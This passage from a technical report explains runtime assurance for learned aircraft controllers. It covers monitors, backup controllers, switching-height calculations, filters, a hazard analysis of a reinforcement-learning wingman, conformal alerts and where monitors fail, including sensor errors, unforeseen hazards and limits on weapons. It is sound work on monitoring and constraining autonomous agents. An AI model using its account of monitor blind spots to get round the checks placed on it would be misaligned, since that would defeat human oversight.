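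Its expected approval date has slipped. Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, gave the expected date as early 2025. By June 2025 the regulators had completed two of their four audits and the target was the end of that year, according to AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025). AOPA, an American pilots' association, reported in October 2025 that certification was still under way. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expects EASA to approve a system that warns of runway overruns first, followed by one for traffic detection.

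PilotEye is meant for level C, because a pilot who gets no warning can still look out of the window. A network that moves the controls near the ground has no such backup unless engineers build one.

### How runtime assurance works

*Runtime assurance* supplies that backup. The unproven controller flies the aircraft while a monitor checks several times a second whether the aircraft can still return to safety. If the aircraft is about to lose that ability, a switch gives control to a backup controller that flies a simple recovery. The monitor, switch and backup contain no learned parts, so engineers can verify them by ordinary methods. The X-62A's safety trips work this way, with a human pilot taking over after the trip.

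Hobbs and Li think this approach is the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers. They identify ASTM F3269, a standard issued in 2017 and revised in 2021, as the first set of certification recommendations for the approach. The standard describes how to keep an aircraft's behaviour within safe bounds when it contains a function too complex to verify. Developers then need strong evidence only for the parts that enforce the bounds. Such a standard is not a rule, but a regulator may accept it as a way of meeting its rules.

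Suppose an agent would crash once every 1,000 hours without help, and the monitor fails on one rescue in a million. If the two fail independently, the aircraft would crash once in a billion hours, which meets the airliner target. It would take 3 million successful recoveries to support the monitor's figure by testing, far more than the Auto GCAS testers flew. But because people wrote the monitor's rules, engineers can make most of the case by analysis.

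This arrangement could also ease the level C limit. ARP4754, the usual guidance for developing aircraft systems, says that if a design has two independent protections against a catastrophe, one can be developed to level A and the other to a level as low as C. A network trained on known answers might then qualify alongside a level A monitor, if the regulator agreed that the two were independent. An agent trained by reinforcement learning would still have to wait for the second issue of the joint standard.

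### How high the monitor must act

For example, an aircraft might be diving at 30 degrees at 200 metres per second, about 450 miles per hour. The backup is a pull-up that bends the flight path at a net 4 g, after subtracting gravity's pull. The pull-up starts one second after the monitor triggers it.

The aircraft loses height at 200 × sin 30°, or 100 metres per second, so the delay uses up 100 metres. During the pull-up it follows part of a circle with radius *v*²/*a*, where *v* is the speed and *a* the net acceleration:

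200² / (4 × 9.81) = 1,019 metres

Levelling out from 30 degrees takes 1,019 × (1 − cos 30°), or about 137 metres of height. The switching rule is therefore to act when the height above the ground falls to

*h* = *v* *t* sin γ + (*v*²/*a*)(1 − cos γ)

where *t* is the delay and γ the dive angle. Here *h* is about 237 metres. The result changes a good deal if one of the numbers does:

| Situation | Height at which the monitor must act |
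|---|---|
| As described | 237 m |
| Delay of 2 seconds | 337 m |
| Net pull-up of only 3 g | 282 m |
| Speed of 250 m/s | 338 m |
| Dive of 45 degrees | 440 m |

A monitor can measure speed and dive angle and continuously recalculate the height at which it must act, but a heavy load that limits the aircraft to 3 g is harder to detect. If the calculation uses 4 g and the monitor acts at 237 metres, the aircraft hits the ground because it needed another 45 metres.

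Engineers therefore add a margin, which makes recoveries start earlier. Auto GCAS's test pilots would tolerate a recovery 1.5 seconds early, which comes to 150 metres in this dive. Pilots' objections to early recoveries don't apply to an agent, but too large a margin may still prevent it from flying low at all.

### Filters that change a command slightly

A full pull-up is a drastic correction for an aircraft that has drifted a little too close to its leader. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, distinguish three designs. A switching design flies a planned recovery and then returns control to the agent. A latched design keeps control until some stated condition is met. A filtering design makes the smallest change to the agent's command that keeps the aircraft within its limits. At each step it solves

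minimise ‖*u*(desired) − *u*‖², subject to the safety limits

where *u* is the command that reaches the aircraft.

The limits have to take effect before the aircraft reaches the boundary. Let *h* now be the distance by which two aircraft exceed their minimum separation. A simple limit is that *h* may shrink no faster than 0.1*h* per second, which lets the wingman approach the boundary but not cross it. At 300 feet beyond the minimum, the wingman may close at up to 30 feet per second, and at 50 feet, at up to 5.

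Limits can conflict. McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering*, studied a simulated spacecraft that had to avoid pointing in forbidden directions, keep its solar panels charged and face a ground station on schedule. At times no command could satisfy every limit. Their filter then relaxes the less important ones, with a very large mathematical penalty so that it does this only when necessary. An aircraft may similarly have to leave its permitted airspace to avoid a collision. Someone has to rank those limits before the flight, and a wrong ranking is a design fault that the filter will apply even if it works perfectly.

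### A hazard analysis of a learned wingman

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues systematically searched for hazards in Have Leash, a flight test that existed only on paper. A network trained by reinforcement learning would fly a wingman into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. A filter would keep the two aircraft apart and the wingman inside the test range. The wingman would be the X-62A or a modified Learjet, with its own safety trips and a safety pilot.

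They listed five kinds of loss, from a death to a failed mission, and six hazards that could lead to them. They then drew every signal between the people, computers and aircraft. For each signal, they asked what would happen if it was missing, wrong for the situation, too early or late, or too long or short, and they set a requirement wherever the result would be dangerous.

Some of the analysis's results would be hard to find in test flights. If the lead aircraft sends a wrong position, the filter may steer the wingman towards it while calculating that they are safely apart, so both aircraft have to check that each position report is plausible. Crews may also redraw the boundary of the test area during a flight. The analysis showed that before the new boundary reaches the filter, someone has to check that the wingman is far enough from it to stop in time.

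The analysis also listed constraints the filter would not enforce, such as staying out of the lead aircraft's turbulent wake and keeping the lead in the safety pilot's view. The network would learn to respect these during training, and the pilot would decide whether to step in. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues require the team to tell the pilot that the filter does not protect against violations of these constraints. A crew that sees the filter work well may otherwise assume that it covers everything.

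The signal diagram also weakens the claim of independence, because the network, the filter and the automatic trips all receive the same position reports. Separate software will not help if those reports are wrong but plausible. In the test, the safety pilot is the only check with another source of information, because the pilot can see the other aircraft.

Many of the requirements rely on that pilot to take over if the filter fails or if the weather or traffic goes beyond the plan. The test would also take place only in daylight and good visibility, with two aircraft, a lead flying a planned route, and no enemy. These are good choices for a first flight test. A Collaborative Combat Aircraft has no pilot on board, so its designers would need a substitute for the pilot in each of those requirements.

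### Statistical alerts for test pilots

Some limits are hard to write as a formula. When a test pilot flies a new aircraft, for example, engineers do not know exactly how it will respond, so they cannot calculate precisely when a manoeuvre will become dangerous. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, built an alert that learns to predict this danger from simulation.

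They simulated moving the rudder sharply one way and then the other on many versions of an aircraft, each with slightly different properties, until they had 50 runs in which the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g. A simple model predicts the aircraft's condition a quarter of a second ahead. The alert sounds if the prediction looks more like the unsafe runs than the safe ones.

The team set the alert threshold using conformal prediction, which guarantees that the alert will miss, on average, no more than a chosen share ε of unsafe runs. In tests on 500 simulated runs, the miss rate stayed within ε. A simpler rule that compared the predicted sideways acceleration directly with 0.5 g worked even better, so the learned comparison is useful mainly when nobody can state the safety limit that simply.

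The guarantee depends on examples of failure. With *N* unsafe runs, the lowest miss rate the method can usefully guarantee is 1/(*N* + 1), so 50 runs give about 2 per cent, and one in 1,000 requires 999 runs. Simulation can produce these easily, but the guarantee assumes that the real aircraft is a typical member of the simulated family. If the engineers misjudged the range of the aircraft's properties, the figure does not apply.

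A quarter of a second is also too short a warning for a pilot, who needs about 2 seconds to begin a recovery. Feldman and colleagues designed the method for pilots, but it may suit runtime assurance better, because an automatic backup could use so short a warning. They tested it on a simplified model of an aircraft's sideways motion and describe the work as a proof of concept.

### Where the monitor still leaves the agent to be trusted

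Runtime assurance removes the need to trust an agent, but only for hazards that engineers specified, that the aircraft senses correctly, and from which it can still recover.

A monitor for height and g-force will not react if the agent flies through another aircraft's wake, unless someone added a check for wakes. Hazard analysis makes such omissions less likely, but it relies on people to imagine what could go wrong, and the agent may do things that are hard to foresee because no person would do them.

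A monitor with a perfect rule can still fail if its sensors are wrong. In the dive described earlier, suppose the altimeter reads 50 metres too high. The monitor acts when the reading is 237 metres, but the true height is 187. The aircraft descends 100 metres during the delay, leaving 87 metres for a pull-up that needs 137.

Recovery also has to be possible from wherever the agent has taken the aircraft. A wingman at the minimum separation has not yet broken a limit, but if it is closing too fast, no command can prevent a collision. Designers have to exclude such states in advance, which requires a good model of how the aircraft moves. The backup can also cause harm if the system has misread the situation. Cruise's car was carrying out its safe response to a side impact when it dragged the woman trapped underneath it.

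A cautious monitor will usually make some needless interventions. Suppose an agent needs intervention once in 1,000 hours and the monitor intervenes needlessly once in 10 hours. About 99 per cent of its interventions will then be needless. Each one interrupts the task, and a sudden pull-up in close formation can cause the collision it was meant to prevent. The people running the programme will be tempted to loosen the limits, as fighter pilots were tempted to switch off their ground warnings. Hobbs and colleagues leave the acceptable rates of missed dangers and false alarms to the designers. An official should see both rates, along with how often each version of the agent triggered the monitor, since an increase may be the only sign that retraining made the agent worse.

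It is much harder to build a monitor for target selection than for height, which a simple instrument can measure. No simple instrument can detect whether an aircraft is hostile, and if a trustworthy one existed, the designers would use it to choose the targets in the first place. The obvious fallback is to hold fire, but as with a lost radio link, a pilot whom the aircraft was supposed to defend may die as a result.

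A monitor can still enforce some limits on weapons. It can block any launch that is outside an agreed area, after an agreed time, not approved by an operator, or aimed at an aircraft broadcasting a friendly identity code. Engineers can verify these checks like any other simple rule, and the checks limit where and when a wrong shot is possible. Within the remaining places and times, the decision depends on the judgement of the agent or of the person who approves the shot.
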